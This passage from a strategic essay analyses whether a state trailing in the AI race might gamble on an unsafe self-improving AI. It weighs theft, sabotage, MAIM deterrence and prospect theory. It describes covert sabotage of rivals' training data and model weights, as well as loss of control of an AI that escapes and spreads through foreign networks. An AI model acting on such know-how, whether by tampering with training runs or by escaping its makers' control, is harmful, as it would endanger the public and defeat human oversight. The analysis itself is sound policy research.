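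The attacker would also need to be very sure of success. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives a standard condition for when a first strike pays:

V > (I + (1 − π)D)/π

Here V is the value of victory, I the burden of mounting the attack, π the chance of disarming the enemy and D the damage from retaliation. If I is small, a 90% chance of success justifies attacking only if victory is worth at least a ninth of the damage from retaliation. At 99%, the threshold falls to a ninety-ninth. A few percentage points therefore matter a great deal, and as Fearon argues, nobody could estimate them reliably for an operation with thousands of steps and no rehearsal.

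Fearon's case is weaker on timing. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) notes that the United States began building its first Columbia-class missile submarine in 2020 and expects to finish it in 2031, and that even modest changes to warheads typically take a decade. In the OpenAI paper *AI and International Security*, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) imagine that AI speeds up research on undersea sensing tenfold from 2030. By 2040 the field would have made a century's worth of progress, before the last of the twelve planned submarines went on its first deployment.

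Some countermeasures, such as decoys and extra mobile launchers, can be fielded much faster than a new submarine. A lead of a few months would therefore probably be too short to disarm China, but a lead of several years might be enough if the leading state had the factories to exploit it. Temporary weaknesses have also occurred before without leading to war. For example, Winter-Levy says the US Navy was good at tracking Soviet submarines for periods between the 1960s and the 1980s.

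This dispute affects how much a trailing state would lose by defeat and gain by victory. If Fearon is right, losing the race would leave China weaker but safe from conquest, much as nuclear weapons protect North Korea, which has 2% of China's population. Winning would also gain China less, because it could not dominate the United States either. Enmity would therefore be low, whereas it would be high if Aschenbrenner is right.

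In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Oscar Delaney of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy estimates about a 70% chance that China will expect to be almost powerless if the United States alone has superintelligence. He treats this as the first step of a longer argument about sabotage. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) adds that the mere impression that a rival can locate a state's nuclear weapons could undermine deterrence.

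### How a weaker system could beat a stronger one

Even if the prize is real, the trailing state has the worse AI, and its most obvious chance of winning is to let that AI improve itself with fewer checks than its rival imposes. Aschenbrenner thinks the leading state might need to pause for six months during an intelligence explosion, or spend much of its computing capacity on safety research. If China skipped these precautions, it could use the time to overtake the United States.

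Parrack's estimate that a leading American laboratory does research 1.9 times as fast as a Chinese one suggests how hard this would be. Chinese models trail American ones by seven months on average, and at that ratio a Chinese laboratory working alone would need about 13 months to make seven months of American progress. A six-month American pause would not be long enough for it to catch up. If China had stolen the American system and started level, it would pull ahead only if caution slowed the Americans by almost half. A six-month pause during a year-long explosion would be just about enough.

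This arithmetic is rough because both sides would speed up as their systems improved, which would probably favour whoever was ahead. A new method could also change the result. Delaney notes that influential people in China are more likely than their American counterparts to doubt that today's language models will lead to superintelligence. Chinese laboratories might therefore look for designs that need fewer chips.

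The Americans could also end their pause as soon as they noticed the Chinese effort, so this kind of gamble works best in secret. It is very dangerous. Hendrycks and colleagues consider loss of control "highly likely" if a state hands AI research over to AI at full speed. If the chance of disaster (d) is above 50%, the chance of victory (w) must be below 50%. By the simple condition d/w < e/(1 − e), the gamble then makes sense only if enmity (e) is above 0.5.

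A trailing state might instead hope for a military surprise. Pruet and colleagues describe "spiky" AI, which is extraordinary in a narrow field such as hacking but unremarkable in others. A country that was behind overall could lead in one such field. Fearon accepts that a state able to shut down its enemy's sensors and communications while protecting its own could gain a great deal in a conventional war, at least in the short run. China's industry might also help, since even a brilliant design has to be built in quantity to be useful.

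Such a surprise might win Taiwan, but it would not win the AI race. American missile submarines would still be at sea, and the United States would have a strong reason to use its own AI with less restraint.

China could also use the dangerous system to sabotage the American AI programme. The system would not need to overtake American AI if it could corrupt American training runs for long enough. Sabotage is easier than inventing superweapons, but the system would face the best defensive AI in the world. Its makers could also easily lose control of an AI that spreads through foreign networks on its own.

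Whichever method China chose, its own data centres would be exposed to attack while it tried. Hendrycks and colleagues write that nobody can currently defend an above-ground data centre against hypersonic missiles. Burying one takes three to five times as long as building a standard one and could push the total cost to several hundred billion dollars. China has few sites as large as Horinger, so the United States would have few targets to hit.

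### Following and stealing

China's easiest alternative to gambling is to keep following closely behind American companies and distilling their models. Delaney stresses that there is no point in the development of superintelligence at which the first to arrive wins everything. A wide gap would make China powerless, but it has little to fear as long as it stays close. While following works, the value of waiting is high and China has little reason to gamble.

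Following the leader would probably stop working when China needed it most. Distillation requires access to the rival's model, and a company whose AI was rapidly improving itself would have good reason to keep it private. The same delay would also leave China further behind. Hendrycks and colleagues say that even a tenfold speed-up would fit a decade of AI development into a year. A seven-month lag would then equal almost six years of progress at the old pace.

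A trailing state could gain access through theft. In 2024, Aschenbrenner thought security at American laboratories was so poor that China could easily steal their methods, and later the weights of an automated AI researcher. According to Rendall and colleagues, some analysts believe espionage could make any lead short-lived. Espionage is cheap compared with building a frontier model, and its main drawback is that discovery would bring retaliation and better security.

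But a stolen model soon goes out of date, and China has fewer chips to run it on. Delaney thinks this shortage might leave China uncompetitive even with the same models. The thieves would also lack the knowledge of the people who trained the system, which would make it more dangerous in their hands. Theft therefore makes waiting more attractive if China can keep stealing models. A single theft just before American laboratories tightened their security could make waiting less attractive, because Beijing would have a much better system to gamble with and no prospect of stealing another.

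### Sabotage and the threat of it

If China could not keep up, it could try to slow the United States down. Hendrycks and colleagues describe increasingly aggressive ways to do this. The first is covert sabotage, in which spies or blackmailed employees tamper with training data or weights, or hackers degrade a model. Training runs are unpredictable, so the victim might not notice the sabotage. The next steps are open cyberattacks on power and cooling systems, then missile strikes on data centres, and finally wider war.

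The lower rungs are fairly safe but may achieve little. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy*, doubts that covert sabotage would reliably delay a project even by months, and expects sabotage to get harder as AI systems take over more of the work and the error-checking. At the ratio used above, a six-month delay in the United States would let a Chinese laboratory close only about three months of the gap, so China would have to repeat the attack or combine it with theft.

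The higher rungs could achieve more. Delaney mentions a nuclear explosion high above the United States. Its electromagnetic pulse could wreck electronics across the country and set AI back by years. It would also risk nuclear war, which is what makes a shared disaster so frightening.

Hendrycks and colleagues hope to rely on the threat of sabotage rather than sabotage itself. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. If every great power knows that its rivals will disable any project that comes close to dominance or loss of control, no power will start one. They believe this already describes the situation between AI superpowers. The threat would also give states leverage to demand inspections of each other's data centres.

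For a trailing state this would be close to ideal. It would prevent the American lead from becoming permanent, and China would not have to attack anyone or trust a dangerous system of its own. It would also discourage China from gambling, since the United States could disable a Chinese project too.

Delaney breaks the argument into three claims and gives each a probability, assuming that the previous ones hold:

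- China expects a sole American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless (70%).
- China responds with sabotage that delays American AI by at least six months (60%).
- The United States backs down rather than risk a world war (60%).

Together, these estimates give about a 25% chance that MAIM slows AI down. They are one researcher's judgement, but they show that several things have to go right for MAIM to work.

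Mowshowitz objects that MAIM needs common knowledge. Each side must take superintelligence seriously, know that the other does too, and expect the other to carry out its threats. States have often failed to follow through on threats. North Korea acquired nuclear weapons because it judged correctly that nobody would go far enough to stop it.

It is also unclear what would trigger an attack. A nuclear launch is unmistakable, but the United States could add computing capacity gradually, without ever giving China an obvious moment to act. Delaney replies that vague threats can also work. Russia does not know exactly which intrusion would make a NATO country shoot down its aircraft, and the uncertainty restrains it. The United States could also make an attack harder by spreading training across many sites or moving it underground, although both would take time and money.

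Delaney's second estimate matters most here. On that estimate, a China frightened enough to consider gambling would probably turn to sabotage instead. That seems right, because China could start with small, deniable sabotage and stop if the Americans offered terms, whereas nobody can take back an AI that has escaped. Beijing would have good reason to try sabotage first, and to gamble only if sabotage failed or looked even more dangerous than gambling.

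### Bargaining, or settling for second place

A bargain would make defeat less bad for the trailing state, but the leading state may not want one. Pimpale argues that the leader has no incentive to join a treaty from which only the trailing state gains. Its promises would also be hard to believe, because nobody could enforce them once it was dominant. Delaney suggests that the United States could train its AI never to help overthrow a foreign government, and to block any attempt to build a successor without that rule, but doubts that Washington would accept such a strict limit on itself. China's bargaining power would come mostly from its ability to follow, steal and sabotage, so it would be better off negotiating before it lost those options.

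China could also accept second place and spend its money on preventing others from exploiting its weakness. Pimpale says a trailing state could build more silos, submarines and mobile launchers, and expects this to work until the leading state's cheaper production gives it the advantage. If Fearon is right about the alternatives to missiles, it could work for much longer. This is probably the best protection China has, because it makes coming second more bearable however fast AI progresses.

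Being much stronger doesn't guarantee control either. Mateusz points out that the United States failed to impose its preferred governments in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq despite its far greater power. A superintelligence might make such efforts easier, but the American advantage over China would start out much smaller than in any of those wars.

Relying on nuclear weapons has its own dangers. A government that feared losing its missiles might keep them ready to launch at the first warning, which makes an accidental war more likely. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) warns that a power expecting its rivals to develop effective missile defence might feel pressure to strike first.

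### When the gamble would beat everything else

A gamble would be China's best choice only if copying had stopped working and sabotage had either failed or seemed more likely to cause a nuclear war than the AI was to escape. Beijing would also have to have lost faith in its nuclear deterrent and have no tolerable bargain on offer, while its own system was still good enough to win. These conditions are unlikely to hold together for long, because a gap wide enough to ruin the alternatives would probably also leave China's system too far behind to win.

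The table illustrates this with invented numbers for a state with an enmity of 0.6 and a system that carries a 20% risk of disaster. Following the earlier rule, it counts only how much the gamble raises the chance of victory above what waiting would give.

| Stage | Chance that the gamble wins | Chance of winning safely by waiting | Highest risk worth taking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying still works | 20% | 15% | 7.5% |
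| American AI begins to improve itself and copying stops | 20% | 2% | 27% |
| A few months later | 4% | 0% | 6% |

A 20% risk is worth taking only in the middle stage. Before then the state does better by waiting, and afterwards its system is too far behind.

How suddenly that stage arrives depends on how AI improves. Pruet and colleagues argue that the weaker side has little reason to attack its rival's programme if AI's benefits appear gradually, but a much stronger reason if they abruptly produce a decisive advantage. The same reasoning applies to gambling. Delaney expects the transition to take months or years, which would probably give Beijing time to notice, but an unexpected breakthrough could shorten it. A successful theft that gave China a far better system could also create the opportunity overnight, as could a false report that the United States had found all of China's submarines.

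A government in that position might have only weeks to decide, and its engineers would have had little time to test the system. The government might also realize too late that the race was nearly over, because the evidence most likely to convince Beijing would be an American system already far ahead of China's. By then the gamble would probably no longer be worth taking.

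## Whether rising powers or declining powers take the risks

Beijing has a reason to gamble early if it expects its position to worsen, and a reason to wait if it expects to keep gaining on the United States. States have long faced a similar choice between starting a war now and waiting until they are stronger. Political scientists disagree about which states choose to fight, and their theories make different predictions for a country that is rising overall but behind in AI.

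### The dissatisfied challenger

According to power transition theory, which the political scientist A.F.K. Organski set out in 1958, the danger comes from the rising power. A hegemon builds an international order that suits itself, and a challenger that gets little from this order grows until it is strong enough to fight for a different one. Organski thought the challenger would attack shortly before overtaking the hegemon, to speed the process up. But in 1980 he and Jacek Kugler tested the theory on more wars and found that the challenger attacked only after overtaking the hegemon.

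Researchers still have not settled when the dangerous period begins, according to *Roundtable XII-2* (DiCicco, Chong and colleagues, 2020), a discussion of Steve Chan's critical book on the subject. They usually treat two states as equals once the challenger has 80% of the hegemon's power, which they measure mainly by the size of its economy. China is below that line at market exchange rates and above it after an adjustment for its lower prices, so it is unclear whether the period has begun.

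The challenger also has to be dissatisfied. The American economy overtook Britain's between 1875 and 1880 without a war, and supporters of the theory say this was because the United States was content with the British-led order. Researchers have tried to measure satisfaction by the similarity of two countries' alliances and by the interest rate a government pays, but neither measure won general acceptance. Sample (2018), in *Power, Wealth, and Satisfaction*, tested a different account on pairs of states between 1950 and 2001 and found that growing wealth tended to satisfy rising states, while territorial disputes made them dissatisfied. China has become much richer, but it also has a territorial claim to Taiwan, which the United States arms.

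The theory does not easily explain why a challenger would act while it is still behind. Jack Levy, a contributor to DiCicco and colleagues, points out that such a challenger would probably lose and would do better to "bide its time", as the Chinese leader Deng Xiaoping advised. Organski also thought attacking from a weaker position would be foolish. By the same logic, China should not bet on a dangerous AI while it trails, unless it has stopped believing that waiting will help.

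### Allison's sixteen cases

Graham Allison of Harvard popularised a similar idea as the "Thucydides trap", named after the Greek historian who blamed the Peloponnesian War on the rise of Athens and the fear it caused in Sparta. The Belfer Center's *Thucydides's Trap Case File* lists 16 cases since the late fifteenth century in which a rising power threatened to displace a ruling one, and 12 of them ended in war.

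The Belfer Center's *Resources and Methodology* explains that Allison's team chose the cases by following standard histories and counted any conflict that killed at least 1,000 people a year as a war. The team says the usual worries about selection bias do not apply because it looked for every case instead of taking a sample. Hanania considers selection bias, unclear definitions and omitted variables each serious enough to rule out using the cases for predictions.

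Hanania's doubts seem justified. The Belfer Center concedes that there is no agreed measure of national power, so its team had to rely on historians to identify rising states, and historians probably pay more attention to rivalries that led to war. Some cases also cover very long periods. One covers the Ottoman and Hapsburg empires from 1526 to 1699, and few neighbouring empires would have stayed at peace for 173 years, whatever the balance of power. A war rate of 75% means little without the rate for great powers whose relative strength did not change.

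The individual histories are more useful because they show who attacked and why. In the 1520s France, the ruling power, pushed allies to invade Hapsburg lands because its king, Francis I, feared encirclement after Charles of Spain became Holy Roman emperor. Sweden was the rising power when it invaded Germany in 1630. Its king, Gustavus Adolphus, had told his nobles that the Hapsburgs were coming closer "as one wave follows another" and that Sweden had to resist them in good time.

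Sweden is the closer match for a China that fears American containment, because it was a growing state that attacked a stronger rival before that rival could close in. But Gustavus Adolphus had good reason to trust his army, which had already beaten Russia and Poland-Lithuania, while a Chinese government that gambled on AI would be trusting a system its own engineers had warned it about.

The First World War is the most disputed case. Allison presents it mainly as a struggle between Britain and a rising Germany. Levy replies in DiCicco and colleagues that their naval race was basically over by 1911–12, and that Germany mainly feared Russia's growing power. On that reading, Germany went to war because it expected to become weaker.

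### The power that expects to decline

In preventive-war theory, fear of decline is the main cause of danger. Levy sums up the logic as "better now than later", meaning that a declining state fights while it still has a good chance of winning. In Dale Copeland's 2000 version of the theory, major wars come from militarily dominant states that fear a steep decline. A rising power has reason to wait, because each year of peace improves its position.

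Powell (2006) argues that rising and declining states can fail to reach a bargain when power shifts by a large amount in a short time, because the rising state cannot commit to being generous once it is strong.

Suppose a declining state would have a 70% chance of winning a war today, and that each side would lose a tenth of what is at stake by fighting, whoever won. Fighting now is then worth 60% of the stakes to the declining state. If its chance of winning later drops to 30%, its rival could expect to get 60% by force, after losses, and would therefore never concede more than 40%. The rival could promise 60% today but would have no reason to keep its word later. If the chance of winning dropped only to 60%, the rival might concede as much as 70%, and a deal would be possible. In this example, war makes sense only if the chance of winning drops by more than 20 percentage points, which equals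 the two sides' combined losses from fighting.

*Shifting Power, Commitment Problems, and Preventive War* (2015) tests the theory statistically. Earlier tests mostly used states' existing power, although the theory is about the power that governments expect. The paper therefore builds a model that forecasts each state's future chance of winning a war against another. It finds that when one state's forecast improves, the other becomes more likely to start a war against it.

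By contrast, Patrick Rhamey, who defends power transition theory in DiCicco and colleagues, cites work by Douglas Lemke which found that hegemons strike first less often than challengers that have already overtaken them. Rhamey also says that studies consistently find war more likely between equals, but *Power, Parity, and Place* (2025) reports that researchers have reached no consensus on whether equality or a large imbalance is more likely to set off military disputes. Great powers overtake one another so rarely that researchers have had to extend their tests to ordinary pairs of states, most of which are very different from two nuclear-armed great powers.

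Preventive-war theory implies that, in the overall contest between China and the United States, Washington has more reason to take risks than Beijing. But rising states sometimes start wars. Monteiro and Debs (2018), in *An Economic Theory of War*, note that the standard models predict they will not, and cite Germany and Japan in the Second World War as weak and rising states that did. They ask what would make such a state expect its situation to get worse. American controls on advanced chips could plausibly have this effect on China, because they limit its growth in the area where it is already behind.

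### The rising power that has peaked

Hal Brands and Michael Beckley use economic growth to explain which powers take risks. In *China Is a Declining Power* (Brands and Beckley, 2021), they told Americans to prepare for a major war because China's rise was ending. China had not started such a war by late 2026, though Beckley has described the danger as lasting about a decade.

One theory is that a long boom gives a country ambitions and a strong military, and a slowdown then makes its government fear that it will never achieve those ambitions. *The Dangers of Peak China* (Beckley, 2023) argues that a fast-growing China could back down in a crisis because its position was improving anyway. A country whose growth has peaked has less reason to back down and still has the means to act.

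Beckley's *Desperate Times, Desperate Measures* identifies nearly a dozen great powers in the past 150 years whose economies grew by at least 3.5% a year for a decade or more, and whose average growth then fell by at least half over the following decade. None quietly accepted slower growth. The United States seized territory in Latin America and East Asia in the late nineteenth century. Russia sent 170,000 troops into Manchuria and Korea, and stopped expanding only when Japan defeated it. France intervened a dozen times in its former African colonies after its post-war boom ended.

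Beckley thinks closed foreign markets and heavy state involvement in the economy make this expansion violent. In the 1930s, when markets were closing, Japan conquered its neighbours. When its growth slowed in the 1970s, world markets were open, and it mostly bought foreign companies. China has a state-led economy and faces rising trade barriers, so by this reasoning its expansion is more likely to turn violent.

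Beckley's cases show that slowing powers rarely become passive, but "expansion" is a very broad category if it includes both buying companies and conquering Manchuria. Most of the targets were also much weaker than the attacker. Of the countries he describes, only interwar Germany and Japan attacked rivals strong enough to destroy them, and an AI gamble would involve that kind of risk. A Responsible Statecraft (2022) review of a book by Brands and Beckley praised their attention to a plateauing China but questioned the comparison with the years before 1914 and 1941.

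It is also hard to tell a peaking power from a confident one. Beckley notes that as growth slowed after 2008, China launched warships faster than any country since the Second World War and rammed more foreign vessels in disputed waters. But a country that has just had a thirty-year boom can afford more ships whether or not its leaders are worried. Beckley concludes from Chinese government documents that economic trouble was at least part of the reason. That is probably right, but it is much less clear how large a part it played.

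Even if Beckley's thesis about peaking powers is correct, it gives more reason to expect China to gamble on Taiwan than on AI. In his account, peaking powers act because they have a temporary advantage to exploit. China may have one in the seas around Taiwan, but not in AI, where it is short of computing capacity.

### Whether time favours China

The case that China has peaked starts with its economy. Beckley says official growth fell from 15% in 2007 to 6% in 2019, and that many economists put the true 2019 rate at about half that. Productivity dropped by more than 10% over a decade, so nearly all the growth came from extra spending and credit. Over the next 30 years China will lose 200 million workers and gain 200 million pensioners. When Beckley wrote, in the early 2020s, it was importing 80% of its computer chips.

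But a country can slow down and still gain on its rival. Agee (2025) concludes that China has clearly risen, both in narrowing the gap with the United States and in its ambition to reshape the international order. China's advantages in electricity and manufacturing, which matter for AI, have kept growing. Its ageing population might also hurt it less than Beckley expects if AI and robots can replace the missing workers. In that case, China would need good AI more than it would need to be first.

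China's willingness to gamble depends on whether its leaders believe the country is rising or declining. Evan Medeiros argued in *Foreign Affairs* in 2024 that Xi Jinping still thinks China is rising, and that many in the Chinese elite believe the United States is in terminal decline. In their view, the gap between the two countries is narrowing even if China's economy is slowing. China Leadership Monitor likewise finds that China's leaders reject the idea that their country has peaked.

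Beijing's public confidence is weak evidence of what it believes, because a privately worried government would say much the same things. Medeiros adds that Xi would be unlikely to share any doubts even with colleagues. But Xi's goal of national rejuvenation has a 2049 deadline, and a government in a panic would probably not plan that far ahead. On balance, Beijing seems to think its position will improve with time, though perhaps with less certainty than fifteen years ago.

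### How a breakthrough abroad could end China's patience

That belief depends on decades of gradual change. An American intelligence explosion could undermine it in months, because China's factories and power stations would matter little if the United States gained a permanent advantage before China could use them. China would then face the large, rapid shift in power that Powell describes, and would have a declining state's motive for preventive action even if its economy were still growing faster than America's.

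Nuclear weapons would rule out the usual response, preventive war, because if fighting does each side more harm than losing everything at stake, no shift in power is large enough to make war worthwhile. Rendall and colleagues nevertheless think a state might risk nuclear war to stop a rival from gaining a decisive advantage, especially if the rival's AI was clearly undergoing an intelligence explosion. A dangerous AI could look like a better option to Beijing, because it might bring victory without a war and Beijing could persuade itself that the risk of ruin was small.

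A patient government would still need to be fairly sure that a rival's breakthrough was coming before it gambled. Suppose Beijing thinks it has a 60% chance of eventually overtaking the United States if no American breakthrough comes first, and no chance if one does. Suppose also that enmity is 0.6 and that using the available system would give Beijing a 20% chance of winning and carry a 20% risk of disaster. By the earlier rule, d/(w − p) < e/(1 − e), Beijing should gamble only if it is at least 89% sure that the breakthrough is coming. If it privately put its long-run chance at 30%, it would need to be at least 78% sure.

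| Long-run chance without an American breakthrough | How sure Beijing must be of a breakthrough before gambling |
|---|---|
| 60% | 89% |
| 30% | 78% |
| 10% | 33% |

The numbers are invented and rest on the assumption that a failed gamble would also cost China its long-run chance. On these numbers, the debate about China's peak seems to matter less than it first appears, unless Beijing is very pessimistic. With moderate doubts about growth and ageing, China would still need strong evidence of an American breakthrough before gambling. If its long-run chance were only 10%, though, believing that a breakthrough was one-in-three likely would be enough, and a false alarm could set off a gamble.

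### Starting a war and releasing an AI

All of these theories explain why states start wars. A government that starts a war can usually expect to keep some control over it. It chooses when and whom to attack, it can offer terms if the fighting goes badly, and the enemy also has reasons to stop. A government could not count on any of these things with an AI that has escaped its makers.

Governments also tend to underestimate how large the wars they start will become. *When Do Power Shifts Lead to War?* argues that the great wars that reshaped the international system began as smaller ones, and that the states involved would have stayed out if they had foreseen how far the fighting would spread. These catastrophes are therefore weaker evidence than they seem about whether states knowingly take such risks. If Beijing's engineers gave it a clear warning, it would know more about the worst outcome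 than the governments of 1914 did, but the comparison would be closer if they told it the danger was remote.

In preventive-war theory, a declining state tries to weaken its rival by attacking the army or economy that threatens to overtake it. The closest equivalent in AI is sabotage of American data centres. So even if an American breakthrough made Beijing feel that it had to act immediately, the theory would predict an attack on the American programme sooner than a gamble on China's own.

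## Losses, desperation and the taste for risk

Psychologists have found that people who think they are losing often take risks they would otherwise refuse. If Chinese leaders react the same way, they might use a dangerous system at odds that a neutral decision-maker would reject. Preventive-war theory doesn't account for this, because it assumes that governments weigh their chances coolly.

### How losses change people's choices

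In 1979 the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky asked people to imagine choosing between a certain gain of 3,000 Israeli pounds, about a month's income for a family, and an 80% chance of gaining 4,000. Four in five took the certain gain. When Kahneman and Tversky turned the gains into losses, 92% chose an 80% risk of losing 4,000 over a certain loss of 3,000, although the gamble was worse on average. Kai Ruggeri and colleagues repeated the study in 19 countries in 2020 and found similar, though sometimes weaker, effects.

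Kahneman and Tversky explained these choices with *prospect theory*. People judge an outcome as a gain or a loss relative to a *reference point*, which is usually what they have now but can also be what they expected or hoped for. A *value function* describes how much each gain or loss matters to them. A loss hurts more than an equal gain pleases, and each extra dollar gained or lost matters less than the one before. People also give too much weight to small probabilities and too little to moderate and large ones.

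In 1992 Tversky and Kahneman put numbers on the theory, using the choices of 25 graduate students. For the typical student, a gain of x was worth x^0.88 and a loss of x was worth −2.25 × x^0.88. A loss with probability p counted as if its probability were

f(p) = p^0.69 / (p^0.69 + (1 − p)^0.69)^(1/0.69).

The formula for gains is the same, with 0.61 in place of 0.69.

Suppose someone must either lose $50 or take a 50% chance of losing $100. The certain loss is worth −2.25 × 50^0.88, or about −70. The 50% chance counts as only 45%, so the gamble is worth −2.25 × 0.45 × 100^0.88, or about −59. The person would therefore prefer the gamble, and would continue to prefer it until the chance of losing $100 reached about 64%.

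The preference reverses when the chance of a large loss is small. Given a choice between losing $5 for certain and a 5% chance of losing $100, the same person weighs the 5% as if it were 11%. The gamble is then worth about −14 and the certain loss about −9, so the person chooses the certain loss. In the 1979 study, 83% of people likewise preferred a certain loss of 5 pounds to a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing 5,000.

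A *loss frame*, the view that one's situation is below the reference point, can therefore make people more cautious as well as more reckless. If Chinese engineers warned of a 5% chance of catastrophe, their leaders might give it twice the weight it deserved. But Kahneman and Tversky noted that people sometimes treat very unlikely events as impossible, so a warning of a one-in-a-thousand chance might have a large effect or none.

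### The same gamble from two reference points

These numbers can be put into the earlier rule for when a state facing certain defeat should gamble, d/w < e/(1 − e), where d is the chance of disaster, w the chance of victory and e the state's enmity. If leaders take victory as their reference point, everything else is a loss and the rule becomes

f(d)/(1 − f(1 − w)) < e^0.88/(1 − e^0.88).

A 20% chance of escaping any loss counts as 33%. If leaders have already accepted defeat, they see victory as a gain and disaster as a loss, and a loss counts 2.25 times as heavily as a gain of the same size.

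The table shows the highest risk of disaster that leaders would accept for a 20% chance of victory. It treats e as an amount of damage, like a sum of money.

| Enmity (e) | Simple rule | Reference point is victory | Reference point is defeat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.2% | 1.4% | 0.3% |
| 0.3 | 9% | 11% | 1.6% |
| 0.5 | 20% | 40% | 5% |
| 0.7 | 47% | no limit | 18% |

At e = 0.5, leaders who feel entitled to victory would accept eight times as much risk as leaders who have got used to coming second. At e = 0.1, even leaders who feel entitled to victory would accept less risk than the simple rule allows, because the risks are small enough for them to overweight. If the reference point is halfway between victory and defeat, the most risk leaders would accept at e = 0.5 is about 22%, so prospect theory makes almost no difference.

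It is hard to say which column describes China. Officials may be used to second place in AI, but they seem to expect China's rise to continue. A permanent American lead would be a large loss compared with that expectation.

Jack Levy, who did much to bring prospect theory into the study of international relations, argues that people get used to gains faster than to losses. After an American breakthrough, Washington might soon treat its new lead as normal and see any Chinese progress as a threat to it, while Beijing still compared its position with the one it held before the breakthrough. Both governments would then be in a loss frame. The effect would probably be strongest in the first weeks or months, which is also when a gamble would be most likely to work.

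### Leaders who thought they were losing

Rose McDermott applied the theory to American presidents in *Risk-Taking in International Politics* (1998). In April 1980 Jimmy Carter sent a helicopter force to rescue American hostages in Tehran. The mission failed and eight servicemen died. McDermott argues that Carter chose one of the riskier options available because he was in a loss frame, with the hostages still captive, the country's prestige suffering and his own popularity down. During the Suez crisis of 1956, by contrast, Dwight Eisenhower was in a comfortable position and took the cautious course of refusing to back Britain and France.

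In *Balancing Risks* (2004), Jeffrey Taliaferro studied great powers that intervened in distant regions, including Germany over Morocco in 1905 and the United States in Korea in 1950. He found that their leaders acted mainly to avoid losing power or prestige, and that they often kept committing resources to interventions that were going badly. An AI gamble could grow in a similar way. A government might begin by letting a system it did not fully trust do a little research in one data centre, then keep expanding the system's role because stopping would mean admitting that the race was lost.

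Kai He's *China's Crisis Behavior* (2016) is the most relevant of these studies. It covers crises from 1993, when the United States accused the Chinese freighter *Yinhe* of carrying chemical-weapon ingredients to Iran, to the island disputes of 2012. Kai He uses the severity of each crisis, the leaders' authority at home and the pressure from abroad to judge whether Chinese leaders were in a loss frame. On this account, leaders in a loss frame tended to choose military or diplomatic coercion, while those in a more comfortable position tended to accommodate the other side.

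This is some evidence that Chinese leaders become bolder when they feel they are losing. But the risks they took were modest, and none carried a serious chance of destroying China. In the Taiwan Strait crisis of 1995–96, the most dangerous of the period, China fired missiles into the sea near the island and could stop whenever it wanted.

### Whether the theory applies to governments and to ruin

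The biggest difficulty is identifying the reference point. A historian who knows that a government took a risk can nearly always find something it was losing at the time, and Levy has long warned that this can make the theory impossible to refute. Kai He reduces the problem by using the same three criteria in every case, but applying them still requires judgment. It is also hard to rule out ordinary rational calculation as the explanation. Carter had no good options in 1980, and a perfectly calculating president might have accepted more risk for that reason alone. Showing that the loss frame mattered would require evidence that a leader chose a gamble that was worse than the alternative by the leader's own estimates, and archives rarely contain such estimates.

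Modern China shows how much prospect theory's predictions depend on the choice of reference point. Its leaders often speak of the century of humiliation that began with the Opium War, and of a national rejuvenation still to be completed. By either standard, China has been in a loss frame since the People's Republic was founded. The theory would then predict a lot of gambling, yet China has not fought a war since 1979. So either Chinese leaders use a less ambitious reference point in practice, or a long-standing grievance affects their choices less than a sudden loss would.

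Another objection is that the original experiments tested individuals, mostly students, whereas politicians have years of practice at making risky decisions. Jona Linde and Barbara Vis tested this in 2017 on members of the Dutch parliament. The politicians departed from standard rational choice in the direction prospect theory predicts, but somewhat less than other people did. People within a government also have different reference points. Carter's secretary of state, Cyrus Vance, thought patience would bring the hostages home, opposed the rescue and resigned over it. Such disagreement restrains a government only if the dissenters are present when decisions are made and are willing to speak up.

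The stakes are the most serious difference. Tversky and Kahneman estimated their parameters from imaginary choices involving no more than $400. Their exponent of 0.88 implies that a loss ten times as large feels only about 7.6 times as bad, but nobody knows whether this holds for the loss of a country. Kahneman and Tversky expected exceptions, and suggested that people's aversion to a loss might rise sharply near the point where it would force them to sell their house.

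A 1980 study by Dan Laughhunn, John Payne and Roy Crum supports them. Most of the 224 managers they questioned sought risk when all possible returns were below target, but most became cautious when one outcome could ruin the firm. That situation resembles the AI gamble more closely than most of the evidence on loss frames does. The result suggests that the prospect of ruin can cancel the taste for risk that losing creates, although the managers had to believe that ruin was a real possibility.

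Whether leaders believe AI is dangerous may depend on how they learned about the danger. In 2004 Ralph Hertwig and colleagues showed that people overweight rare events when someone tells them the probabilities, but tend to underweight them when they learn from experience, partly because they have seen few or none. A written warning about loss of control would therefore push Chinese leaders towards caution, while years of using AI without a disaster would push them towards taking the risk.

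### Leaders with nothing left to lose

Some desperate leaders gamble on a long shot because failure would leave them personally little worse off than giving up. This is called *gambling for resurrection*, and it doesn't depend on how people perceive losses. George Downs and David Rocke brought the idea into the study of war in 1994, arguing that a leader who expects to lose office after a defeat has a reason to keep fighting a hopeless war. Victory might save the leader's career, and the extra damage of a worse defeat falls mostly on other people. Economists had already described the same behaviour in failing banks, whose owners make wild investments because depositors or the state will cover the losses.

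Suppose that e is 0.2 for China as a whole, and that a system has a 20% chance of winning the race. Under the simple rule, the country should accept at most a 5% risk of disaster. A ruler who expected to go to prison after losing the race might have a personal e of 0.9 and would accept any risk, even if he were calm and estimated every probability correctly.

A loss frame, by contrast, can affect a leader whose job is completely safe. The two problems also need different remedies. Offering China better terms might move its reference point or soften its sense of loss, but it would not help a ruler whose rivals at home would use any concession as grounds for removal. A promise of safe retirement would help with gambling for resurrection but do little about a loss frame.

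In *War and Punishment* (2000), Hein Goemans argues that moderately repressive leaders are the most likely to gamble in this way. They repress enough to make enemies but not enough to control them, so they risk exile, prison or death even after a modest defeat, and a catastrophic one can hardly make things worse for them. Democratic leaders usually lose only their office, whether the defeat is small or large. Highly repressive rulers can often survive a small defeat because they can crush the opposition afterwards.

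China today looks more like the highly repressive type. The party could probably survive coming second in AI, especially since losing the race would involve no formal surrender and censors could deny the loss. It is less clear how secure Xi Jinping himself would be.

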